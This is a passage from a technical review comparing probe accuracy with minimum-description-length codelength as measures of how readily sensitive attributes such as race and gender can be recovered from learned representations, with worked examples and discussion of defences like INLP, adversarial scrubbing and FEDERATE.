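Voita and Titov use eleven blocks. The first ends at 0.1% of the dataset, and each later end point is roughly double the one before, so the last three blocks end at a quarter, half and all of the data. Maheshwari and colleagues use the same points for sensitive attributes. With 10,000 labels, the first block has 10 and the last has 5,000. The code needs ten probes, the last of which trains on half the data. Short early blocks are useful because the loss tends to change fastest when the probe has seen few examples.

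Memorisation doesn't shorten this code, because each probe encodes only labels that were not in its training data. It saves bits only if it has learned something that carries over to new people. The online code is also called "prequential". Dawid's *Prequential Analysis* explains that the word combines "predictive" and "sequential", and that the method avoids over-optimism by never using an observation in its own forecast. The effort a probe needs appears as extra bits in the early blocks, where Alice has to rely on probes that still predict poorly.

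Some practical details can change the result:

- **Zero probabilities.** If the first ten people are all men, a probe that simply copies the observed proportions gives "woman" a probability of 0, and the first woman then costs infinitely many bits. Grünwald and Roos recommend smoothing such estimates. One standard rule adds half a person to each group, which gives "woman" a probability of 0.5/11 and a cost of 4.5 bits.
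- **Overfitting in the early blocks.** A large network trained on few labels can make confident mistakes and do worse than the uniform code. For one of Blier and Ollivier's networks, the cost per label fell below that of the uniform code after 1,000 images, but the running total stayed above it until 5,000. They shortened the code by letting Alice and Bob switch between models, including copies of one network that had trained for different lengths of time.
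- **The order of the labels.** A different order gives the early probes different training data and changes the total. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, advise using one order for every comparison or averaging over several.

The variational and online codes estimate the same quantity but sometimes give different lengths. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photos in ten classes, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 89,000 bits and their best online code 45,300, compared with 166,000 for the uniform code. Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar lengths for linguistic labels, and suggest that the gap on CIFAR-10 came from the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times, while the variational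 code requires a probe with a distribution over its weights and a different loss function.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 people each have a binary attribute, and one encoder produces vector A for each person while another produces vector B. For simplicity, the blocks end at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels. After training on the first 100 labels, the probe has an average loss on the next block of 0.95 bits per label for A and 0.50 for B. After training on the first 1,000, its average loss on the last block is 0.70 bits per label for A and 0.35 for B.

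| Block | Labels | Probe's training data | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | None (uniform code) | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 × 1 = 100 |
| Second | 900 | 100 labels | 900 × 0.95 = 855 | 900 × 0.50 = 450 |
| Third | 9,000 | 1,000 labels | 9,000 × 0.70 = 6,300 | 9,000 × 0.35 = 3,150 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 7,255 bits | 3,700 bits |

Both codelengths are shorter than the uniform code's 10,000 bits, so both vectors leak the attribute. If a probe trained on all 10,000 labels correctly classified 90% of new people with either vector, accuracy would be the same for A and B, and only the codelength would show that the attribute is harder to learn from A.

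Researchers often report compression instead of the codelength itself:

compression = L_uniform / L

Compression is 10,000 / 7,255 = 1.38 for A and 10,000 / 3,700 = 2.70 for B. A higher value means more leakage. Blier and Ollivier report the inverse, so their compression ratio of 0.27 for the online code on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a compression of about 3.7.

A compression of 1 means that the code was no shorter than the uniform one, but a value above 1 does not always indicate leakage. On the German reviews, where gender has an entropy of only about 0.81 bits, a probe that had learned only the proportions of the labels would reach a compression of about 1.24 even if every vector were identical. For an unbalanced attribute, a fairer baseline is n H(Z), the number of bits needed to send the labels when Alice and Bob know only the proportions.

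### The area under the loss curve

The online codelength, which is the sum in the table, is also the area under a graph of the probe's loss on the next labels against the number of labels Bob has received. Each block adds a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is the loss per label.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, use this graph to relate several measures of a representation. If Alice and Bob retrained the probe after every label, the expected codelength would be

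L = Σ L(i)

where L(i) is the expected loss on a new person of a probe trained on *i* labels, and the sum covers the whole dataset. This is the area under the loss curve from 0 to *n*. The usual way of scoring a probe, which is to train it on all the data and test it once, takes only the height of the curve at *n*. Mutual information depends on the height that the curve would approach with unlimited data and a probe flexible enough to represent the true probabilities.

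Two vectors can therefore have curves that end at the same height but have different areas under them. A's curve stays high for much longer than B's, which drops quickly. A larger dataset also extends the curve further along the axis, which increases the area and therefore the codelength.

Using blocks makes the area larger. In the example, the probe that encodes the last 9,000 labels has trained on only 1,000, even though Bob receives many more along the way. Suppose Alice and Bob also retrained the probe at 5,000 labels, and its loss on A then fell to 0.45. The last 9,000 labels would cost 4,000 × 0.70 + 5,000 × 0.45 = 5,050 bits instead of 6,300. The total for A would be 6,005 bits, which is 17% lower for the same vectors. Codelengths are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same block ends.

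The long last block accounts for 3,150 of the 3,555 bits that separate A from B, so most of the difference reflects the quality of a probe trained on 1,000 labels. With the usual block ends, a single probe trained on the first half of the data encodes the other half of the labels. This makes an online codelength closer to an ordinary held-out loss than the description of Alice and Bob might suggest, though the earlier blocks add information about how quickly the probe improves with more labels.

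### Separating the cost of the probe

A code can be long because the attribute is hard to learn or because even a fully trained probe predicts it badly. The variational code keeps these apart, since it has one term for the weights and one for the labels. For the online code, Voita and Titov get a similar division by subtraction:

model cost = L_online − L_final

L_final is the Shannon codelength of the same *n* labels under a probe trained on all of them. It is the number of bits Alice would need to send if Bob already had the trained probe. The remainder is the number of extra bits she sends because Bob starts without it.

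Suppose the final probes for vectors A and B both have an average loss of 0.30 bits per label on the 10,000 labels, so L_final is 3,000 bits for each. The model component of the code length is then 7,255 − 3,000 = 4,255 bits for A and 3,700 − 3,000 = 700 bits for B. The two probes predict equally well, but the one for A took about six times as many bits to learn.

On the graph, the model's description length is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) use this area to define how simple a model is. A model is simple in this sense if a network can learn it from few examples, which is different from having few weights. Voita and Titov nevertheless found that the model description lengths from the two codes followed similar trends.

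The online code encodes only labels, so it isn't obvious that the difference measures the model's description length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, give a partial justification. They prove that, on average, the difference is at least as large as the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights, given how those weights vary with the training labels. The proof requires the final model to fit its training labels well. In 3 of their 99 experiments on one image dataset, small networks fitted so badly that the difference was negative, which a description length cannot be. A probe on a well-protected vector may also fit its training labels badly, so the result may not apply to some of the vectors a defender cares about most.

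The subtraction can also count memorised labels as knowledge of the attribute. If the vectors reveal nothing about a balanced attribute, and the probe memorises every training label and outputs 0.5 for everyone else, the online codelength is 10,000 bits, the same as the uniform code. But L_final is zero because the final probe has memorised all the labels, so the model cost is 10,000 bits.

Donoway and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting *n* times the final model's loss on new people from the description length. They call the difference the excess description length. The memorising probe has a loss of 1 bit on new people, so its excess description length is 10,000 − 10,000 = 0. This result is more useful for a privacy test because the probe has learned nothing that would help an attacker identify anyone else's attribute.

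### From short codes to long ones

The parts of this method are much older than its use on representations. Rissanen's two-part code dates from 1978 and the online code from 1984. Grünwald and Roos credit the online code to papers published that year by Rissanen and by the statistician Philip Dawid (*Present Position and Potential Developments*). Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the variational approach to neural networks in 1993.

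Blier and Ollivier returned to these codes in 2018 and used the online code to show that deep networks with millions of weights compress the labels of their training images, even when the code length accounts for the model. This resolved a conflict between the networks' good predictions and the principle that a good model gives a short description of the data, since describing millions of weights would seem to require a long one.

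Two years later, Voita and Titov replaced the images with vectors from a frozen language model, and the image labels with linguistic properties such as parts of speech. Other researchers had already tried to make accuracy scores more informative by shrinking the probe or giving it less training data. Voita and Titov point out that these methods measured effort indirectly. The variational code accounts for the probe's size and the online code for the amount of data, and neither requires the researcher to choose a limit by hand.

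In that work, a short code is desirable because it means that a simple probe, or one trained on few examples, can find the parts of speech in the language model's vectors. Maheshwari and colleagues compute the same online codelength for a sensitive attribute instead of a linguistic label, and they prefer a long code because a higher MDL means that the attribute is harder to retrieve. In the worked example, a linguist would choose vector B and a defender would choose vector A. A successful defence should therefore lower the probe's accuracy and the compression but raise the MDL.

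How much A helps the defender depends on how many labels an attacker can get. A probe trained on 1,000 labelled people would have a loss of 0.70 bits per person on A and 0.35 on B. Trained on all 10,000, it would be correct for about 90% of new people with either one. Limited data is a reasonable assumption for some attackers, such as those Song and Raghunathan studied, who had 10 to 50 labels per value. But an attacker has to collect the labels only once, and can then apply the trained probe to any number of other vectors from the same encoder.

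The reversal also changes which errors are dangerous. Any code that Bob can decode is at least as long as the shortest possible code, and a weak or badly trained probe makes the measured code too long. This error leads a linguist to underestimate how clearly the vectors encode a property, while a defender overestimates how well they hide an attribute. The defender also has less reason to look for the error, because the score looks good.

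One safeguard is to compute the codelength with several kinds of probe and report the shortest, just as Öztürk and colleagues report the most accurate of four attackers. To account for choosing the best of four probes after seeing the results, we add the 2 bits Alice needs to tell Bob which one she used.

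## Does description length tell more than accuracy?

Voita and Titov turned to codelength because accuracy had given puzzling results in linguistics. Probes could predict made-up labels, and they did almost as well on vectors from untrained networks as on vectors from trained ones. Codelength separates these cases more clearly, but critics dispute whether it is needed for that. Privacy complicates the question because an attacker can use any probe that works, including one that a linguist would dismiss.

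### Made-up labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word of a sentence at each of three layers. At layer 0 the vector depends only on the word, so "love" has the same vector in every sentence. At layers 1 and 2 it also depends on the surrounding words. The probe had to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, choosing from 45 tags.

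For comparison, Hewitt and Liang built a "control task". They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, and used it for every occurrence of the word. If "love" was assigned the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb everywhere. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and remember its tag. This works on the test sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

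Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The results for layer 1 were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained 0.1 points on real tags and more than 20 on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech, since the same network could learn an arbitrary labelling nearly as well. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with high accuracy and high selectivity. To build such probes, they had to shrink the hidden layer, penalise large weights or train on fewer sentences. Dropout, the usual way to regularise a probe, did not reliably help.

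Selectivity does not measure the probe alone, because it also depends on how easily words can be recognised from their vectors. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from layer 2. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem with a method that probes a language model by prompting it. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe.

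A control task of this kind would add little in most privacy tests. If researchers split the data by person and gave each person a random label, nothing the control probe learned in training would carry over to the test set. It would score about the base rate, so selectivity would be about the same as the usual measure of accuracy above the base rate.

A more useful control preserves a pattern that the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a language model's internal state into another run will succeed. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperform this control, with an average AUROC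 advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. In He and colleagues' X-ray example, a similar control would shuffle the chest-tube labels among patients with the same diagnosis. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could use only the diagnosis, so the real probe's advantage would measure what the vector reveals about chest tubes beyond the diagnosis.

### Untrained encoders

The other puzzle came from networks with random weights. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared networks trained on tasks such as translation with an untrained network of the same type. When the probes were trained on all the available labels, they predicted parts of speech only a few percentage points more accurately from the best trained network than from the untrained one. With fewer labels, the gap was much larger.

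An untrained network mixes the words of a sentence together but has not learned to discard any of them. Zhang and Bowman found that probes identified neighbouring words better from its vectors than from those of any trained network. A probe trained on many labelled examples can identify the words from such vectors and learn the usual tag for each.

Hewitt and Liang saw the same pattern when they ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network. A linear probe on the result scored 96.3%, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's layer 2. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for layer 2, so the probes seem to have reached nearly the same accuracy for different reasons. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that random labels and random representations are equivalent as controls.

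A linguist subtracts the untrained network's score to isolate what the model learned in training. A defender has no reason to subtract it, because an eavesdropper who can predict gender from an untrained encoder's vectors has still learned the writer's gender. The baseline only helps the defender locate the cause of the leak. If the untrained encoder leaks as much as the trained one, the leak comes from the text, and retraining on a different task may not remove it.

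### Accuracy and codelength side by side

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a design Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. They trained it on 950,028 words and measured accuracy on 56,684 others. The codelengths below are for the training labels, in thousands of bits (kbits). The uniform code would need more than 5,000 kbits.

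| ELMo layer | Labels | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real tags | 93.7% | 163 | 173 |
| 0 | Random tags | 96.3% | 267 | 302 |
| 1 | Real tags | 97.5% | 85 | 96 |
| 1 | Random tags | 91.9% | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | Real tags | 97.3% | 103 | 115 |
| 2 | Random tags | 89.4% | 612 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags have a much longer codelength, which means they are harder to extract. The real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence, which a layer 0 vector does not reflect, so even the best possible probe makes some mistakes. A word's random tag never changes, so a probe that has memorised it is always right. The codelength is longer because the probe has to memorise the random tag of every word separately, whereas words with the same real tag tend to have something in common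 that the probe can learn from a few of them.

These random tags still compress well because a word keeps its tag. Once the probe has learned the tag, later occurrences of the word take very few bits to encode. The random image labels that Blier and Ollivier used did not compress well, because each image had its own label and no label helped to predict another.

The variational code also shows how many bits describe the probe, and this part of the code was several times longer for random tags than for real ones. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Training it on layer 0 kept 33 and 49 of these units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags.

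Voita and Titov then varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers and five widths from 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of the ten settings, but both codes were shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed. The probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2 with one seed, and 97.38% and 97.48% with another. The codelength was shorter for layer 1 with all five seeds.

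This is good evidence that codelength reflects something that accuracy does not, but the evidence is limited. The reversal occurred only on layer 0. On layers 1 and 2, accuracy was higher for the real tags in every setting. The unstable ranking involves differences of less than 0.2 percentage points, or about 100 words in the test set, and which of the two layers leaked would matter little to an attacker.

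Codelength was also less stable for labels that were hard to extract. On layer 0, the online code for real tags stayed between 163 and 173 kbits across the ten probe settings. For random tags it ranged from 275 to 438 kbits, mostly because narrow probes were worse at memorising. A defence that makes an attribute hard to extract may therefore also make its codelength depend more on the probe.

In another experiment, Voita and Titov used seven linguistic tasks to compare ELMo with a version that kept the trained layer 0 but had random weights above it. For parts of speech on layer 1, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one, and the online codes were 192 and 294 kbits. The random model's code was about 1.5 times as long, while its error rate was about twice as high (4.3% against 2.2%). Accuracy appears less sensitive than codelength partly because, near 100%,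 even a doubling of the error rate changes accuracy by only a few points.

Codelength did not always favour the trained model either. When the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, layer 2 of the trained model had higher accuracy than that of the untrained one (92.2% against 90.4%) and a shorter online code, but its variational code was slightly longer (56.8 kbits against 54.3).

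On layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones. That ordering is wrong only if real tags ought to score higher, and it would be a mistake for a defender to assume so. Someone with 950,000 labels can predict the random tags correctly 96.3% of the time, despite the long code.

### Repetition in the test data

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) instead attributes the strong results from untrained encoders to test sets that were too easy. The paper examines 17 datasets for ten linguistic tasks and counts the test items that also appear in the training data with only one label. A probe can get these right by memorising them. Such items make up 97.1% of the test set in the part-of-speech dataset that Voita and Titov used for their first experiment, and 3.4% in a dataset about relations between nouns.

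They then removed these items and tested ordinary probes on the rest, using the language models BERT and RoBERTa and randomly initialised copies of both. On the filtered part-of-speech data, a probe with one hidden layer scored 84.3% with trained BERT and 48.8% with random BERT. Filtering reduced accuracy more for random encoders than for trained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. Accuracy alone can therefore separate trained encoders from random ones, provided memorisation does not help on the test set.

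The explanation is strong but incomplete. The reported drops imply that trained BERT scored about 97% before filtering and random BERT about 83%, which is already a clear gap. The random copies also had random word embeddings, which probably made them a weaker baseline than Voita and Titov's, where layer 0 was trained. Filtering also failed to separate trained from random encoders on some tasks. On one filtered dataset, a linear probe predicting whether two words are grammatically linked scored 63.9% with trained RoBERTa and 64.2% with random RoBERTa.

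Ray Choudhury and Kalra go on to argue that MDL probes are not inherently better at comparing encoders. They cite a standard approximation for the cost of a simple model with *p* weights and *n* labels:

model cost ≈ (p / 2) log₂ n

If two encoders produce vectors of the same size, *p* and *n* are the same for both, so describing the probe would take the same number of bits. The codelengths would then differ only in how well the probe fits the labels, which ordinary training already measures.

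Ray Choudhury and Kalra did not compute any codelengths to test this, and the approximation is far off for probes of this size. A linear probe on ELMo has 46,125 weights, so with 950,028 labels the approximation gives about 458 kbits for the weights alone. Voita and Titov measured 82 kbits for weights and labels together on layer 1, with a much larger probe. The approximation becomes accurate only when there are very many labels per weight. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit the claim to some large datasets and say that it is not a general criticism of MDL probes.

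The finding about repetition matters more for privacy. Splitting the data by person removes the most obvious repetition, but two patients' notes may share a template, and two employees' emails may share a signature. If the same template appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can memorise which attribute value goes with it. Whether that counts as leakage depends on whether the attacker's targets use the template too.

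### Loose codes

The usefulness of a codelength depends on the code that produces it. On the MNIST digits, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took about 22 kbits and their best online code took 4.1 kbits, a wider gap than on CIFAR-10. The networks with the shortest variational codes were also small and comparatively inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the network with the shortest variational code classified fewer than 70% of new photos correctly, while the one with the shortest online code classified 93.3% correctly.

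Voita and Titov's results do not follow this pattern, since the variational code was shorter in every row of the table above. But Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) repeat the warning in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They note that variational codelengths are often loose and depend heavily on the choice of prior, and they use the online code instead. Ray Choudhury is a co-author, so at least one sceptic of MDL probes has still used them.

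Sun and colleagues train a probe to predict whether a language model took its answer from a supplied text or from memory, using the importance scores that an explanation method assigns to words in the text. They train the probe on the first 10% of the examples, update it after every ten more, and average the codelength over ten random orders. They also estimate mutual information from each example's nearest neighbours. The two measures showed similar trends, so in that study codelength mostly confirmed the result of a simpler measure.

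### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between the vectors and the labels, and a better probe gives a tighter lower bound on that quantity. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the vector encodes the property or the probe has learned the task, because a probe can predict the property from new vectors only if those vectors carry the information.

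They also object that control tasks give each word a single fixed tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult, and that the best possible probe for such labels is a lookup table. They add that selecting probes for high selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

If an encoder gives every sentence a different vector, someone could in principle recover the sentence from the vector, so the vector contains exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. This makes mutual information useless to a linguist comparing encoders, which is an awkward consequence of their position. It is also a serious concern for a defender, because without added noise or some other deliberate loss, such an encoder hides nothing from an attacker with unlimited data and computing power.

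Real probes fall well short of that limit. Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT on parts of speech in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors should be at least as informative, since one can in principle recover the word from them, but BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the probe's average loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data, and they call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

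Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose one that depends on how many labels the learner has seen:

I_θ(R → Z | d_N) = H_θ(Z | d_N) − H_θ(Z | R, d_N)

Here d_N is a set of *N* labelled examples. Each term on the right is the expected loss on a new example for a learner that has updated its beliefs on that set. The learner in the first term ignores the vector, and the one in the second uses it. The difference is how much the vector reduces the expected loss, in bits per person, for a learner with *N* labels.

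This quantity can be negative. With very little data, Pimentel and Cotterell's learners overfitted BERT's large vectors and did worse than if they had only counted how common each label was. With more data, the quantity approaches the mutual information if the learner's model family includes the true probabilities.

The definition connects the two sides of the dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob use this learner and update it after every label. The values for every *N* from 0 to *n* − 1 then add up to the expected number of bits that the vectors save them over a code that learns only the label proportions. Codelength sums over all training set sizes, while the strongest-probe argument concerns the limit of unlimited data.

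### Choosing a measure for the attacker

A probe can be useful to an attacker even if it is not selective. Suppose a probe learns that notes mentioning a particular clinic usually come from patients of one ethnic group. A linguist might call this memorisation, but it lets the attacker infer the likely ethnicity of new patients at that clinic. Pimentel and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing for privacy than for linguistics. A defender who expects an attacker with a large labelled dataset should train the strongest probe available on as many labels as possible and report how well it predicts. If it predicts well, the representation leaks the attribute even when the code is long.

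The effort needed to extract an attribute matters when labels are scarce. In the earlier worked example, an attacker with 100 labels for a balanced attribute would gain 0.05 bits per person from vector A, compared with 0.50 from B. A defender has good reason to prefer A if attackers cannot get more labels.

The total codelength is a rough measure of leakage even for an attacker with few labels. For an attribute with two values, Song and Raghunathan's attackers would have 20 to 100 labels. With 10,000 labels and the usual block boundaries, the probes trained on 20, 40 and 80 labels encode only 140 labels, or 1.4% of them, while the probes trained on 2,500 and 5,000 labels encode 75%. The total therefore mostly reflects how well attackers with thousands of labels would do. Researchers who compute an online code already have the loss for each block. If they published those losses, a defender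 could look up the loss for the probe whose number of training labels is closest to the attacker's.

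## What have the two scores shown about sensitive attributes?

In published experiments on attributes such as race and gender, probe accuracy and MDL codelength usually rank defences similarly. When they don't, a developer who relied on accuracy would choose a different defence from one who relied on codelength.

### The datasets

Most of the results come from five public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Main task | Sensitive attribute |
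|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect tweets (DIAL, Twitter Sentiment) | Tweets in African American or Standard American English | Positive or negative sentiment | Race, inferred from dialect |
| Bias in Bios | Almost 400,000 biographies from the web | Which of 28 occupations the person has | Gender |
| CelebA | Over 200,000 photos of faces, with 40 yes-or-no descriptions of each | Whether the person is smiling | Sex |
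| Adult Income | 48,842 records from the 1994 US census | Whether the person earns over $50,000 | Sex |
| PAN16 | Tweets | Whether the tweet mentions another user | Gender and age |

A score on the tweet dataset measures how well the vectors reveal dialect, which is an imperfect stand-in for race because a Black writer may tweet in Standard American English. The biographies contain pronouns, so almost any good encoder will reveal gender unless something removes that information. For CelebA, Maheshwari and colleagues give their encoder 38 of the yes-or-no descriptions instead of the photo, so their results are not about images of faces.

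### Scrubbing race, gender and age

*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) tested a form of adversarial training on tweets, biographies and five collections of dialogue. The system passes each text through the language model BERT and then a small network, the scrubber. A discriminator learns to predict the attribute from the scrubber's output, while the scrubber learns to produce outputs for which the discriminator gives each value about the same probability. The researchers also tried penalising the discriminator's correct predictions. For attributes with two values, the scrubber then learned to make the discriminator predict the opposite value, which a new probe could reverse.

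They then trained new probes and reported F1 and the online codelength (MDL). Each cell below gives F1 followed by MDL, which appears to be in thousands of bits. Random guessing would give an F1 of 50.

| Representation | Race, tweets | Gender, PAN16 | Age, PAN16 | Gender, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 74.3 / 242.6 | 60.9 / 300.5 | 57.7 / 302.0 | 99.2 / 27.6 |
| BERT fine-tuned on the main task | 81.7 / 176.2 | 68.6 / 267.6 | 59.0 / 295.4 | 62.3 / 448.9 |
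| Scrubber output | 58.2 / 290.6 | 48.6 / 313.9 | 50.5 / 315.1 | 57.1 / 449.5 |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on the main task, had opposite effects on the tweets and the biographies. Training to recognise sentiment in the tweets made race easier to predict, by both scores. Training to recognise occupations in the biographies hid most of the information about gender, although it was not designed to. Scrubbing then lowered F1 by another 5.2 points but increased MDL by only 0.1%, so almost all of the increase in MDL on the biographies came from ordinary fine-tuning.

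The biography results need some caution, because the fine-tuned encoder reached an F1 of 99.9 on occupation, while other studies of this dataset report accuracies of about 75% to 86%. The texts may still have contained job titles, which would let the encoder discard nearly everything else, including the pronouns. If so, fine-tuning on biographies without titles would hide gender less well.

On PAN16, the researchers also scrubbed age and gender separately. Scrubbing only age lowered the F1 for gender from 69.3 to 62.6, slightly more than scrubbing only gender did (to 64.2). Scrubbing both lowered the F1 for gender to 54.4 and raised its MDL from 192.0 to 230.9. The two attributes seem to share some cues, so protecting one can partly protect the other.

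A stronger encoder also held more information about race for the defence to remove. Before any defence, a probe predicted race from fine-tuned BERT with an accuracy 31.2 points above chance, compared with 14.5 points for the older type of network that Elazar and Goldberg used. After each team's defence, accuracy fell to 8.2 points above chance for BERT and 4.8 points for the older network.

### FEDERATE and its rivals

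FEDERATE, a method by Maheshwari and colleagues, combines noise with adversarial training. It rescales each vector so that the absolute values of its coordinates add up to 1, then adds random noise to every coordinate. The noise provides a formal privacy guarantee, and the adversary receives only the noisy vector.

They compared FEDERATE with four other defences. "Adversarial" uses only the adversary, and "Noise" uses only the noise. "Three adversaries" trains several adversaries at once and pushes them to use different aspects of the vector. INLP (iterative null-space projection) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier.

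The table gives leakage in percent followed by MDL, averaged over five seeds. A good defence has low leakage and a high MDL, and the MDL values are comparable only within a column.

| Defence | Tweets | Biographies | CelebA | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.56 / 15.21 | 75.92 / 173.99 | 81.30 / 67.82 | 78.19 / 16.38 |
| Adversarial | 88.06 / 16.16 | 69.47 / 206.78 | 87.00 / 46.61 | 78.20 / 16.10 |
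| Three adversaries | 88.03 / 15.85 | 68.24 / 222.35 | 84.38 / 51.11 | 81.37 / 13.50 |
| INLP | 80.27 / 24.82 | 59.91 / 253.36 | 66.00 / 100.17 | 74.54 / 19.93 |
| Noise | 66.29 / 21.10 | 62.23 / 241.22 | 59.01 / 103.93 | 68.12 / 19.38 |
| FEDERATE | 61.74 / 22.94 | 56.92 / 257.94 | 65.49 / 98.53 | 70.25 / 18.10 |

On the biographies, both scores rank all six rows in the same order, with FEDERATE best. Both also show that adversarial training without noise is unreliable. It did not reduce leakage on the tweets, and on CelebA it made sex easier to predict than with no defence.

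Noise alone did better than FEDERATE on CelebA by both scores. The amount of noise may have differed, though, so the adversary may not have made the results worse. For each method, the researchers chose the settings that gave the fairest model within one percentage point of the best accuracy on the main task, without selecting for privacy.

### Where the scores disagree

The paper states that FEDERATE "consistently outperforms INLP in all dimensions" on the tweets and biographies. On the tweets, FEDERATE's leakage is 18.5 points lower, but INLP has the better (higher) MDL.

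The difference in MDL is small compared with the variation between runs. INLP's 24.82 has a reported spread of 3.28, and FEDERATE's 22.94 has a spread of 1.25, so with five runs each the reversal could easily be chance. The leakage gap is far too large to be chance, which leaves the question of why such a large difference in accuracy comes with no clear advantage in codelength.

The two scores disagree in a similar way on the Adult dataset. FEDERATE does better than INLP on accuracy by 4.3 points, but INLP does better on MDL, and FEDERATE's results again vary a lot between seeds. The comparison between INLP and Noise is more reliable because both had stable results. Noise has 6.4 points less leakage, with spreads below 1 point, but INLP's MDL is higher by 0.55, with spreads of about 0.35. INLP's MDL is within about 1% of the value for random vectors.

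In an appendix, Maheshwari and colleagues concede that INLP and Noise are slightly more private than FEDERATE on CelebA and Adult. For INLP, only MDL supports this, because INLP's leakage is higher than FEDERATE's on both datasets.

Nearly all of the disagreements involve INLP. Without it, the two scores rank the other five rows identically on the biographies, CelebA and Adult, and disagree on the tweets only about the order of the three weakest rows, which have almost the same scores. At least three explanations are possible, but no one has tested any of them on these results.

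The two scores may come from different data. The leakage probe trains on the validation set and predicts the test set. For MDL, the paper describes the blocks only as percentages of "each dataset". But a random vector scores 265.44 on the biographies, which, if the unit is a thousand bits, is close to one bit for each of the roughly 256,000 training labels. This suggests that the researchers computed MDL on training data. If they did the same for the tweets, the two scores would measure different things, because they had arranged the training tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, while the test tweets were balanced.

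As in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment with gender, sentiment alone would then give a probe 80% accuracy, using 0.72 bits per label, but it would not help on the balanced tweets. FEDERATE's vectors preserve sentiment better than INLP's, with main-task accuracy of 75.15% compared with 67.62%. FEDERATE's vectors could therefore give a shorter code for race on the training tweets while revealing less about race on the test tweets. This explanation wouldn't apply to Adult, where the researchers did not alter the proportions.

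Another possibility is that overfitting made the probe too confident. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used the same scikit-learn classifier with its default settings on tweets, and the labels took 1.75 bits each after scrubbing and 1.06 bits each after ordinary fine-tuning, although the uniform code uses only 1. Overconfidence can raise the loss about this much. A probe that is right 62% of the time but gives every guess a probability of 95% would have an average loss of 1.69 bits. If INLP's vectors led to more confident mistakes than FEDERATE's, their MDL would be higher for a reason unrelated to privacy. The loss of each probe on each block would help to check this, but the paper reports only totals.

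The explanation that best fits the theory is that INLP leaves a signal that takes many labels to learn, but the amounts of data on Adult count against it. INLP removes what a linear classifier can use, so a probe has to find a curved boundary instead, which could produce a long code and high final accuracy. However, the leakage probe trained on the validation set, which has about 9,800 records. If the code covers the 29,300 training records, the probe for its last block trains on about 14,700. A signal that was learnable from 9,800 records should have helped the probe encode at least half of the labels.

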